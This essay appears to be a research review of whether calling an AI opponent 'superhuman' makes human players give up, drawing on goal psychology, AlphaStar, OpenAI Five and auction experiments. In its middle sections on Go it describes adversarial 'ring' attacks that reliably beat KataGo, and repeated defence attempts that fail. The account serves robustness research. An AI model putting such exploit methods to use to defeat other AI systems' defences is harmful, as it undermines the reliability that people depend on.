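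Psychologists distinguish goal disengagement (letting a goal go) from reengagement (taking up a new one). The new goal can be a scaled-back version of the old one, so a player who stops trying to win and tries instead to survive for ten minutes has done both. The two have different associations with wellbeing. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 1,421 effects from 235 studies. People who let goals go reported slightly less distress (a correlation of −0.12) but no more wellbeing (−0.03, indistinguishable from zero), and they made a little less progress towards their goals (−0.13). People who took up new goals reported more wellbeing (0.26) and less distress (−0.21).

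On this evidence, a player who finds something else to aim for may well be better off than one who just gives up. Having an alternative also seems to make it easier to let go of a goal. The review *You have to let go sometimes* cites a study in which people who were optimistic and felt in control abandoned unsolvable anagrams sooner if they had another task to turn to.

Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate, though, because many of the studies measured everything at one time, results varied widely, and journals may have favoured positive findings. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* reports that people who disengaged more readily had less positive emotion, self-esteem and confidence in their abilities, although it can't show which came first. Much of this research also relies on questionnaires about how people generally respond when they have to give up a goal,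 not how they respond in one match against an AI.

A more basic problem with using these findings to defend a player who gives up is that they mostly concern goals people can no longer reach, or can reach only by sacrificing too much. They suggest that letting go of a hopeless goal can be healthy, but they don't show whether beating this AI is hopeless, which the label may have led her to misjudge.

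### People also hold on too long

In experiments where researchers can work out the best time to switch goals, people tend to switch too late. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, had 30 people fill fishing nets with one kind of seafood at a time. They were paid only for full nets, and switching to another kind meant emptying the net. They were more reluctant to switch than a near-optimal model, especially when the net was fuller. The same paper tested 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to a region at the front of the brain that tracks progress towards a goal were less prone to sticking with a goal too long, and so did better at the task.

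People hold on to a goal too long even when they would lose no progress by switching. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) describes a card game in which players collected sets of seven tokens and could move between sets without losing any. One set was always easier to complete than the others, and every 30 rounds a different set became the easy one. Players tended to stay with the set they had nearly finished, even when they would have done better to move. They did better when they were told the odds (for example, that one set had an 80% chance of yielding a token and the others 20%), though they weren't told which set was which. Even then, they fell well short of the best strategy.

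Neither task had an opponent, and in both, people were holding on to progress they had already made. A StarCraft player who reads "superhuman" before the match starts has no progress to hold on to, so these results don't rule out that the label makes people give up too soon. They do suggest researchers should look for both errors, giving up too soon and persisting too long. If an experiment records only players who give up, the label would look harmful even if it mostly stopped people from wasting effort on hopeless games.

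### How to measure a shift

The simplest way to find out whether players' goals have changed is to ask them before and after the disclosure. The options should include "undecided", and a comparison group should answer twice without learning anything in between, because some people will change their answer anyway. After every third round, Aenugu and O'Doherty asked players which set they were pursuing. Players' next choice matched their stated goal 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the experiment. Asking doesn't seem to have prompted players to switch, since about 30% of switches came straight after a question, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

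Matching actions to goals is harder in StarCraft than in the card game, where each card belonged to one set. A StarCraft player may pull her army back either to survive or to prepare a better attack. Researchers therefore need to define what behaviour they will count as evidence before they look at any matches.

| Marker | What to count | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Resigning from positions that players of the same rank sometimes still win | She wants to start another game |
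| Stalling | Moves that delay defeat but can't help her win, such as hiding a building in a far corner | She hopes the AI will make a mistake |
| Abandoned attacks | Turning back before meeting resistance, where players of the same rank usually press on | She was scouting, or it was a feint |

These markers shouldn't go into a single defeatism score. A player who surrenders after four minutes is plainly not trying to last longer, but one who hides buildings may be, so a single score would hide the change of goal that the study is meant to detect.

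*Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* (Ntoumanis, Healy and colleagues, 2014) shows why studies of goal change need to measure behaviour as well as ask people about it. In the first experiment, 66 athletes tried to cycle a set distance in eight minutes while a computer gave them false feedback that put the goal out of reach. Afterwards they rated how easily they had let the goal go. Athletes who had pursued it out of enjoyment or personal interest found it harder to let go, but easier to take up other goals. The researchers acknowledge that some riders had probably set themselves a shorter distance partway through, but they had no behavioural measure to confirm it. In the second experiment, they recorded whether people persisted, quit or moved to an alternative task, and when they realised the goal was out of reach. A StarCraft study needs that timing too, because a player who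 gives up after reading the label is reacting to different evidence from one who gives up after losing her army.

Researchers also need to know how likely the player thinks she is to win. Hullman and colleagues recommend rewarding these estimates with a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which people do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule fines the player the square of the gap between her forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If she believes her chance is 15% and reports *r*, her expected fine is 0.15(1 − *r*)² + 0.85*r*², which is lowest when *r* is 0.15.

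Paying a player for an accurate forecast works badly if she is forecasting her own match. With £10 at stake, a player who has forecast a 2% chance of winning loses £9.60 if she wins and almost nothing if she loses, so the payment gives her a reason to lose. A player who plans to prolong the game instead of trying to win also has a reason to give a low forecast, even if she thinks the AI is beatable. It is better to ask how many of 100 players of her rank would beat this AI if they tried to win throughout, and to score her answer against the result of one such match, picked at random. A second, unpaid question can ask how she would do herself if she tried to win. If she thinks others could win but she couldn't, she is doubting her own ability more than she is overrating the AI.

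Researchers can combine these measures to find out what went wrong. Suppose a player's threshold is 10%, and after the disclosure her estimate of her own chance falls from 15% to 2% and she begins to stall. If matches between similar players and the AI put her true chance at 15%, her switch was a mistake, and her changed belief explains it. Researchers would still need a comparison group to show that the disclosure changed her belief. If her estimate had stayed at 15%, they would have to look for another reason, such as a change in what she wanted.

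It's worth checking before the experiment that such a mistake would lose players enough points to matter. If their true chance of winning is 11% and their threshold for switching is 10%, they lose only 1 point out of 100 by switching, so they have little reason to decide correctly. Researchers could use a weaker AI, or award fewer points for survival, so that giving up on winning is clearly the worse choice.

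## Finding out whether a superhuman AI can be beaten

A player who stops trying to win makes a mistake only if her true chance of winning was good enough, so judging her decision requires finding out what that chance was. Calling the AI "superhuman" does little to establish that chance, because people use the word for an AI that wins nearly all its games, one that acts or calculates faster than any person, and one that nobody can reliably beat. A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

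Speed is the least informative sign of whether an AI can be beaten. Earlier StarCraft programs could carry out tens of thousands of actions per minute but had never beaten even strong casual players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. The researchers' own program got worse when they raised its speed limit during training. A player therefore learns very little about her chances from reading, as some of the personas in Chua and colleagues' study did, that her opponent performs far more actions per minute than people do.

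A high win rate is better evidence of strength, but it is an average over the opponents the AI happened to face. An AI might beat 999 of every 1,000 players and lose every game to the remaining one, who has found an attack it can't counter. Its average win rate would be 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate would be zero. Which rate matters to a player depends on whether she knows the attack or could learn it in time to use it.

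### Kasparov resigns a game he could probably have drawn

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against Deep Blue, an IBM computer that evaluated about 200 million positions per second. He won the first game and resigned the second. Chess players on the Internet then analysed the final position and found that he could have drawn. Schaeffer and Plaat recount in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that his team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He thought for five minutes and conceded that he had missed the draw.

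Kasparov could have given up a bishop and then either won it back or forced a draw by checking the white king endlessly. Deep Blue had allowed this by mistake, because the drawing line ran slightly further ahead than it could search. The Independent reported that a member of Deep Blue's team announced on stage during the third game that the machine had analysed the move and also evaluated it as a draw. However, Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn", and a poster in a later forum thread, *Deep Blue*, cites computer analysis that gives White practical chances even after Kasparov's best move. Even if the draw was uncertain, Kasparov gave up a real chance of half a point.

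Kasparov may have resigned out of deference, assuming that a machine that had outplayed him would not have left him a way out. To establish this, we would need to know that he would have looked harder for a draw against a human opponent. Some of what he said afterwards is consistent with deference. He couldn't understand how Deep Blue had found a subtle bishop move that he thought only the world's top players could find, and then missed an "easy" draw. He even suggested that people might have been choosing its moves. Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation, that he saw defeat coming after being outplayed all game and didn't want to drag it out. The reference publisher EBSCO describes him as believing that Deep Blue had a winning position, but a player who resigns would believe that of any opponent, so it isn't evidence of deference.

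If Kasparov did defer to Deep Blue, it was not because of a label, since most experts had predicted that he would win the match easily. Deep Blue's play in that one game changed his mind, so this would be an opponent effect. The people who found the draw needed no further games, only the final position and enough doubt about the result to examine it. Deep Blue was also not close to unbeatable. Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth game and lost the match by only 3½ points to 2½.

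### AlphaStar's rating and its loss to MaNa

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program built by the AI company DeepMind, shows how much a result depends on the conditions of the match. In December 2018 it played five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Every game was on the same map, and both sides always played the same one of StarCraft's three races, which wasn't the one TLO played professionally. AlphaStar also got information on all visible units at once, while human players have to move a camera around the map.

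DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributed the system's wins over MaNa and TLO to better decisions, not faster clicking. It gave average speeds of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, the company added that TLO's keyboard technique had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

DeepMind also trained a version that had to use a camera. On the company's internal leaderboard, it was almost as strong as the version that had won all ten games. A prototype of the camera version, trained for seven days, lost to MaNa in a live exhibition game in January 2019. MaNa scouted carefully and met an army made up mostly of one kind of unit with an overpowering force of another. This was his sixth game against AlphaStar, and someone who had concluded from the first five that the program was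 unbeatable would have had little reason to play it. But MaNa beat a different version from the one he had lost to, so his win doesn't show that he could have beaten the earlier one.

Vinyals and colleagues then tested AlphaStar on StarCraft's public matchmaking system. This version viewed the game through the in-game camera and could perform at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. The final version played 90 games from anonymous accounts and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser and co-author, wrote that AlphaStar had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman". His rating was about 6,335, slightly above AlphaStar's highest rating of 6,275.

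By the paper's formula, a player rated *r* beats an opponent rated *s* with a probability of about Φ((*r* − *s*)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chances below come from applying the formula to AlphaStar, rated 6,275.

| Player's rating | Estimated chance of beating AlphaStar |
|---|---|
| 6,335 (TLO) | 54% |
| 5,800 | 20% |
| 5,500 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 1% |
| 3,500 (better than about 78% of players) | Less than one in a million |

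How hard AlphaStar was to beat depended on the player. It was practically unbeatable for most people on the ladder, but a top professional had roughly even odds against it.

These estimates assume that nobody has learned how to exploit the program. Opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar couldn't study how it played or prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform under repeated play.

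### The public plays OpenAI Five

OpenAI did run a test with repeated play, using its program OpenAI Five. The program played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against a team of strong players but lost the third game, after the audience deliberately gave it an awkward set of characters (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost two games to top players at a major tournament, although according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0 in a version limited to 17 of the usual 117 characters.

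OpenAI then opened OpenAI Five to the public for a long weekend. OpenAI said in its announcement that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and that it didn't know how far this was true of OpenAI Five. Irpan (2019), writing before the event, fully expected somebody to find a trick that OpenAI Five handled badly.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, or 0.6%. But people abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that the AI won, sometimes right after the teams had chosen their characters and before the main game had begun. If we leave those games out, people won 1.0%. If everyone had played on, people would probably have won less than 1.0%, since they mostly abandoned games they were losing, but more than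 0.6% if even a few of the abandoned games were winnable.

Neither average describes the most successful team, which won 10 of the 42 games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reported that the team won them in a row and consistently used split-pushing, which means attacking several parts of the map at once. Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five as relying heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing may have kept it out of the fights it was best at. If the team had only a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the odds against ten straight wins would have been more than 10²² to 1. Even a team with a 50% chance would win ten straight games only about once in a thousand attempts.

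WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so a team that found a weakness could keep using it. The winners also tended to be very good. The first was a professional team from Thailand, and GamesBeat put the average rating of the 115 winning players at 6,500. The winners had come to look for a way to win, since a team that took the world champions' defeat as proof that nobody could beat the program would have had little reason to enter.

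### A weakness in Go programs that players had missed

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program published in 2019, is far stronger than any person, and many enthusiasts and professionals use it to practise and to analyse games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat KataGo. Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves, but these programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo. They learned only from their own moves and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

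The strongest attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home equipment. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it.

Amateurs can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Ratings can't represent a circle like this, because they put all players in a single order of strength. This is a reason to treat the AlphaStar estimates above as averages, which could be badly wrong for a player who has found a weakness.

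In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and often until one move before it lost the ring. If an AI opponent reports that a player has a 90% probability of defeat, as in Chua and colleagues' study, the figure could therefore come from a real calculation and still be badly wrong.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the years people had been playing KataGo. After the attacking program found it, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and a co-author of the paper, learned the attack from the program's game records. Without computer assistance, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat virtually any opponent, human or AI.

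Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They looked for weaknesses anyway, reasoning that KataGo had to have some because Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. People who thought a superhuman program must be perfect would not have used that much computing power to look for weaknesses.

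### Attempts to repair KataGo

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against an updated network. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching over a hundred times as many positions per move.

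Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the developers' defence on later networks, along with two other defences. A newly trained attacker won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which was searching about 1,000 times as much as it needed to be superhuman. The researchers also trained KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at the same level of search. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched much less.

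The third defence was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness. Ring attacks beat that program too. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which a person can easily learn to defend against. Later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat, but up to 2024, stopping a known attack was little evidence that a defence would stop the next one.

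### Most players would still lose

Even so, an ordinary player's odds are poor. More than 99% of the teams that played OpenAI Five never beat it. Human players missed KataGo's weakness for years, and finding it took a great deal of computing. A player who hasn't heard of the ring attack and is unlikely to stumble on it is right to put her chance of beating KataGo close to zero, even though it can lose.

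These cases are all successes, and a team that searches for a weakness and finds nothing has less to publish, so we can't tell from them how often superhuman systems have a weakness that people could use. I think they show more clearly that an attack can be easy to copy even if it took a lot of computation to find. Pelrine needed only game records, and other people have since used ring attacks to beat several top Go programs. A player's chance of winning may therefore depend on whether she has read about the attack.

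### Estimating a win rate from a few games

To estimate a particular group's chance of beating a superhuman AI, a tester should recruit people of similar skill and have them play the exact version the group will face. The rules should also match, including the maps, the limits on the AI's speed, and how much players may practise or read beforehand. Paying recruits for wins gives them a reason to keep trying. Counting resigned and abandoned games separately also helps, because if people give up early because of the AI's reputation, the test will understate the group's chance of winning.

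A run of defeats is only limited evidence that an AI can't be beaten. If a player's chance of winning each game is *p* and games are independent, the probability of no wins in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. For 30 games, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05 gives about 9.5%, so a player who has lost all 30 could still have a nearly one in ten chance of winning each game. A quick approximation of the bound is 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

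| Games without a win | Upper bound on the chance of winning | Approximation (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

MaNa's five defeats in December 2018 were therefore compatible with a chance of up to 45% of winning a game against that version of AlphaStar. If a player should keep trying to win whenever her chance is above 10%, she would need about 30 defeats in a row to justify giving up.

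The bound assumes that the games are interchangeable. If three people play 30 games between them, we learn a lot about those three and much less about everyone else, so to estimate how newcomers do, it's better to have 30 people play once each. The bound also covers only the strategies that the testers used. KataGo won 50 straight games against the original attacker, which put the attacker's chance of winning a game below about 6%. That was a fair estimate until the attacker learned a new strategy.

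People learn too, so the tester should also have some players face the same unchanging AI many times, and should report the results by game number. Suppose 20 players play 15 games each and win 6 of the 300, or 2%. If all six wins came in the players' last five games, they won 6% of those 100 games, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%. A player who faces the AI once should probably give up on winning if her threshold is 10%. A player with the same threshold who plans to play all evening can't yet tell whether to give up, and losing the early games may be worthwhile for what she learns from them.

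The search for weaknesses should be a separate exercise, since most players in an ordinary test have neither the skill nor the time for it. Organisers can invite the strongest players they can find, publish recordings of every game and offer a prize for the first repeatable way to win. If they can run the AI themselves, they can also train a program against it. If anyone succeeds, the organisers can teach the method to a fresh group of ordinary players and measure the win rate again, because an attack that only an expert can carry out won't help ordinary players.

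## Testing what a label does, apart from the opponent behind it

Suppose testers have found that ordinary players beat a particular AI in 15% of games, and want to know whether calling it "superhuman" makes players give up. They can isolate the label's effect by changing only how they describe the AI. They would need to repeat the comparison with a second AI to learn whether the label has the same effect there.

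Ferraz and Houf did both in an auction played by 1,033 pairs (two people, or a person and an AI). They preregistered the experiment, recording their main outcomes in advance. Their AI was not superhuman, and bidding in an auction is very different from playing StarCraft, but the experiment shows how to separate the information effect from the opponent effect.

### An auction in which the loser also pays

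Two players bid for a prize of 100 points in an all-pay auction. Each click raises a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest bid. When the round ends, both players pay what they bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Only the player who is behind can end the round, either by conceding or by letting ten seconds pass. Each pair plays 30 rounds.

Under these rules, a player can have a reason to bid more than the prize is worth. Suppose she has bid 95 points and her opponent has bid 100. If she concedes, she loses 95. If she bids 105 and her opponent concedes, she spends 105 on a prize worth 100 and loses only 5. But her opponent now faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb well past the value of the prize.

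Whether she should bid again depends on how likely she thinks the opponent is to concede. She has to pay her 95 points whatever she does, so the new bid costs her only 10 more and may win her 100. At any price, she gains on average from the extra bid if the chance that the opponent then concedes is above 10%. If she thinks the opponent will never concede, she should stop at once. A description of the opponent that changes her estimate of that chance should therefore change her bids.

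The median price was 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than 100 over their 30 rounds, and 3.8% averaged more than 200. Ferraz and Houf compared medians so that these few pairs wouldn't dominate the results.

### Two agents and nine true descriptions

In the first session, 206 pairs of people played each other, knowing that their opponent was human. Ferraz and Houf used about 104,000 of the players' decisions to train two AI agents. Both agents predict whether to bid or concede. They also predict how long a person would take to respond, so that they don't bid faster than people do.

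The imitating agent learned to do what people typically did. The optimising agent learned from the same decisions, but gave more weight to those that had turned out better than usual for a player in that position. A penalty kept its choices from differing too much from the imitating agent's. Neither agent kept learning during the experiment, so neither adapted to the person it was playing.

With these agents, the researchers could vary the description without lying to anyone. The table gives the number of pairs in each condition.

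| What participants read | Faced a person | Faced the imitating agent | Faced the optimising agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| "a human" | 206 | – | – |
| "AI trained to imitate humans" | – | 52 | – |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | – | – | 55 |
| Human or imitating AI, even odds | 28 | 59 | – |
| Human or optimising AI, even odds | 27 | – | 59 |
| Imitating or optimising AI, even odds | – | 54 | 55 |
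| Human or "AI", even odds | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| "an AI" | – | 55 | 53 |

The even-odds descriptions let a researcher give two people the same information but different opponents, without lying to either. The researcher can't truthfully tell someone who is about to face a person that she will face an optimising machine, but can tell her that there is an even chance of either and then draw the opponent at random.

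Ferraz and Houf analysed all the conditions together with one regression:

*price* = *α* + *β* × (opponent faced) + *γ* × (opponents named as possible) + *error*

Here *α* is the median price for pairs who read only "an opponent" and faced a person. A separate *β* for each agent measures its opponent effect. Four *γ*s measure information effects, one each for naming a human, an imitating AI, an optimising AI and an unspecified AI. If someone reads that she will face either a human or an optimising AI, the *γ*s for both apply.

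### What the words changed

Naming a human as a possible opponent raised the median price by 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 12.6. Naming an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 16.2. Naming "an AI" or "an AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect. Facing either agent instead of a person lowered the price by about 9.3 points, whatever the participants had read.

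The regression adds these effects together, so it gives a prediction for each combination.

| What participants read | Opponent | Predicted change in median price |
|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | Person | 0 |
| "an opponent" | Optimising agent | −9.3 |
| Human or optimising AI | Person | −2.1 |
| Human or optimising AI | Optimising agent | −11.4 |
| "AI trained to play optimally" | Optimising agent | −18.1 |

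A simpler experiment comparing only the first and last rows would have found a fall of about 18 points, but it couldn't have shown that roughly half of that fall came from the wording. The predictions do assume that a description has the same effect whoever the opponent is.

To judge whether people gave up, we need to know which bids they stopped making. A player can raise when behind, in response to the opponent, or raise again when already ahead. In an exploratory analysis, Ferraz and Houf found that people raised more often while ahead if they had read that the opponent might be human, and less often if they had read that it might be an optimising machine. The descriptions made no detectable difference to how often people responded when they were behind.

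These players mainly stopped pushing up the price when they were already winning. That doesn't look like defeatism, because a player who had given up on winning would concede sooner when she fell behind. Ferraz and Houf suggest that pushing up the price may look futile against a machine that plays optimally. We can't tell from the bids alone whether anyone's goal had changed.

### Whether holding back was a mistake

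In this auction, restraint usually saves the two players money overall. If the price is *P* and the loser stopped one step behind, they pay *P* and *P* − 5 for a prize of 100, so together they make 105 − 2*P*. At the median price of 50, they make 5 points. If the price falls by 8.8 points, they make about 23, and if it rises by 6.7, they lose about 8. On these figures, the description that left the players worse off was "a human".

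An individual player may still lose by bidding less, because her opponent may win more prizes. If she saves 9 points per round, she comes out ahead only if the lower bids lose her fewer than nine prizes per hundred rounds. We can't determine this from the median price, because it doesn't show who won.

Ferraz and Houf also found that both players finished with a profit in 14.9% of pairs of people but only 5.1% of pairs that included an agent. The difference came from the agents, and the descriptions had no detectable effect on it. Two people sometimes settle into a truce and take turns winning at low prices. The agents had little chance to learn this, because both players finished with a profit in only 28 of the 206 pairs the agents learned from.

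Restraint is also harder to judge because the agents never conceded when they were only one step behind. A person could win a round against them only by raising again while ahead, and reading "trained to play optimally" discouraged this move. Holding back could save points against a person, who might concede after a single raise, but it could take away the only way to win against an agent. Participants had no way of knowing in advance that the agents played this way.

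The description may also have made the optimising agent sound better than it was. The agent won 49.9% of its rounds and finished the median match 85 points down, although a few very profitable matches raised its average to 171 points. The description was accurate about how Ferraz and Houf had trained the agent and contained no claim that it played optimally, but a participant could easily have read it that way and thought the agent wasn't worth competing with.

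Mistakes also cost participants little money. Participants earned a penny for every 5 points, so bidding 8.8 points less in all 30 rounds would have saved at most about 53p. Anyone who finished below zero got no bonus, so a player who was 400 points down near the end could bid recklessly at no cost. An experimenter who wants to call such bidding a mistake should make losses affect participants' pay.

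### Weak points in the evidence

After the last round, 78% of participants guessed that they had faced an AI, including 61% of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human, so people may not believe a description even when it is true. The human description raised prices even though most of the people who read it ended up disbelieving it. They may have believed it while they were bidding, since nobody asked them until the end.

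A more serious weakness is that Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions by session rather than by person. The large session with the certain "human" description ran first, in February 2026. Every pair that read about an optimising AI played between 19 and 22 March, when all the sessions with the optimising agent ran. Some pairs read other descriptions on those days, which reduces the problem, but if the people who signed up then were more cautious bidders, some of their caution could look like an effect of the wording.

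The evidence for each of the two label effects on its own is fairly weak. Their p-values are 0.026 and 0.018, and a strict correction for testing four descriptions would require a value below 0.0125. The evidence for the 15.5-point gap between the human and optimising descriptions is much stronger (p < 0.001). However, these calculations treat every pair as independent, which may overstate the certainty if sessions differed.

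If Ferraz and Houf measured the effect of the words "an AI" about as precisely as that of the optimising description, the margin of error was around 7 points either way, so they may have missed a moderate effect. The most direct test of capability disclosure compares people who read "an AI" with people who read "AI trained to play optimally" before facing the same optimising agent, but only 108 of the 1,033 pairs belong to those two groups.

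Some of the exploratory findings also depend on how the data are analyzed. In one version of the paper, people who read that they might face a human reacted more to how fast the opponent bid. In another version, which has finer controls for the round and the level of bidding, this difference disappears. The finding about raising while ahead is also exploratory, so another experiment should test it before anyone relies heavily on it.

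### Guessing against language models

An easier way to isolate an information effect is to have people choose before they see the opponent do anything. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) did this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, using a guessing game with 72 students. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share the prize.

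If you expect both opponents to choose 50, your best number is about 29, because the average of 29, 50 and 50 is 43 and two-thirds of that is 28.7. If you expect both opponents to work this out and choose 29, your best number is about 17. Repeating the argument eventually leads to 0, which is the right choice against opponents who also follow the argument to its end.

The students chose 29 on average when their opponents were other students, and 23 when they read that their opponents were two "advanced language models", ChatGPT and Claude. The number who chose 0 rose from three (4.2%) to eleven (15.3%). Six of those eleven explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize, which is an unusual expectation in a contest but makes 0 a sensible choice.

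Both models had chosen 50. Against two guesses of 50, every number from 0 to 49 wins. A student who chose 0 made the target 22.2, which was 22.2 away from her own guess and 27.8 away from the models' guesses, so she won even though she had greatly overestimated her opponents. Choosing lower numbers against the models therefore didn't cost anyone money, and it earned money for any student who would otherwise have chosen 50 or more.

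Students who chose 0 were lucky that both models made the same guess. Against two opponents who choose numbers above 0, a guess of 0 wins outright only if the higher number is less than 1.25 times the lower one. If the models had chosen 20 and 40, the target would have been 13.3, and the model that chose 20 would have beaten a student who chose 0. Overestimating an opponent can therefore be harmless or lose the game, depending on what the opponent does.

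Some of the fall from 29 to 23 may have come from practice. The students made all their choices against people before playing the models, and people tend to choose lower numbers the longer they think about the game. In one of the four sessions, the relevant choice against people was the first choice the students made. Without that session, the fall shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). Barak and Costa-Gomes could have avoided the problem by having half the students play the models first.

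The paper attributes the shift mainly to the students with the greatest strategic ability, identified from other tasks in the same experiment. About 36% of these students chose 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the rest. This is plausible, since a student has to see why 0 is the logical answer before expecting a machine to choose it. But the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.066), and the paper gives the size of the high-ability group as 12 in one place and 17 in another. This evidence is too weak to conclude that an AI discourages experts more easily than other people.

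### When people hardly adjust

Other experiments have found little response to an AI opponent. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (*Not Yet*, 2026) ran three tournaments of the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The first tournament had only human entries, the second added a small number from language models, and the third had equal numbers from people and models.

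The 215 people with valid entries could submit a different plan for each tournament, but their plans changed little. The share who concentrated on exactly five states was 54.6% in the first tournament, 50.2% in the second and 48.3% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their plans on the rules of the game and treated the models much like human competitors.

There are more mundane explanations. People filled in all three plans on one form, so repeating the first was easiest. They also had little to gain by changing, because plans with five strong states did significantly better than nearly even splits in all three tournaments. And the form described the new opponents only as popular modern language models, without saying how well they played. That description is close to the label "an AI" on its own, which didn't detectably change people's bids in the auction either.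 Anyone who treated the models as ordinary opponents was right not to be intimidated, since people took the top ten places in both mixed tournaments.

In *Do I want to work with this AI?*, Asbach (2024) and two colleagues report an experiment on human opponents who have help from an AI. They asked 613 people to imagine an auction for something they badly wanted. In the scenario, the participants had set themselves a limit of $150 and a rival had just bid that amount. They then said how likely they were to bid $155. The rival had either no help or help from a person, a plain AI, or an AI with a name and a face.

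People were less likely to break their limit when the rival had help, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The kind of help made no detectable difference. With about 150 people per group, the margin of error for comparing two kinds of help was roughly 8 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The participants also had no money at stake.

The result is useful here because Asbach described every helper, including the human one, as aiming to help the rival use "an optimal bidding strategy". People held back from the supported rival whether the strategy came from a machine or a person. This fits the auction result of Ferraz and Houf, where the label "trained to play optimally" made a difference and the label "an AI" didn't. The students in the guessing game also read that the models were "advanced".

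People may respond more to a hint that an opponent plays well than to its being a machine. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, and the label "a human" raised bids in the auction although it gives no information about skill. Researchers could easily test the idea by describing human and AI opponents in the same terms.

### Decades of computer opponents

Economists and psychologists have put people up against computers since the 1960s, mostly to control what the opponent does. March reviewed 90 of these experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), later published in a journal as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021). He found that people often behave differently towards computers, usually more selfishly and more rationally. They also often learn to exploit computer opponents, even when they know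 little about how the computers work and even when the computers respond to what they do. One exception is a market experiment in which people beat many simple learning programs but couldn't beat one that just imitated others.

Most of these programs were far from superhuman, so their record is weak evidence about whether people give up against a much stronger machine. It does suggest that people generally keep looking for an opponent's weaknesses after learning it is a computer.

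Some of the older experiments also tried to hold the opponent fixed. In one series, participants decided how much of their money to put into a shared fund, and the computers repeated contributions that other people had made in an earlier session. Participants gave about half as much as they did in groups of people. The opponents' choices don't explain the difference, because people had originally made them. But the label wasn't the only thing that changed. Nobody received the computers' earnings, so a generous participant would have been giving to no one. Changing the opponent from a person to a machine often changes who benefits from a choice, and researchers need to keep that constant or measure it separately.

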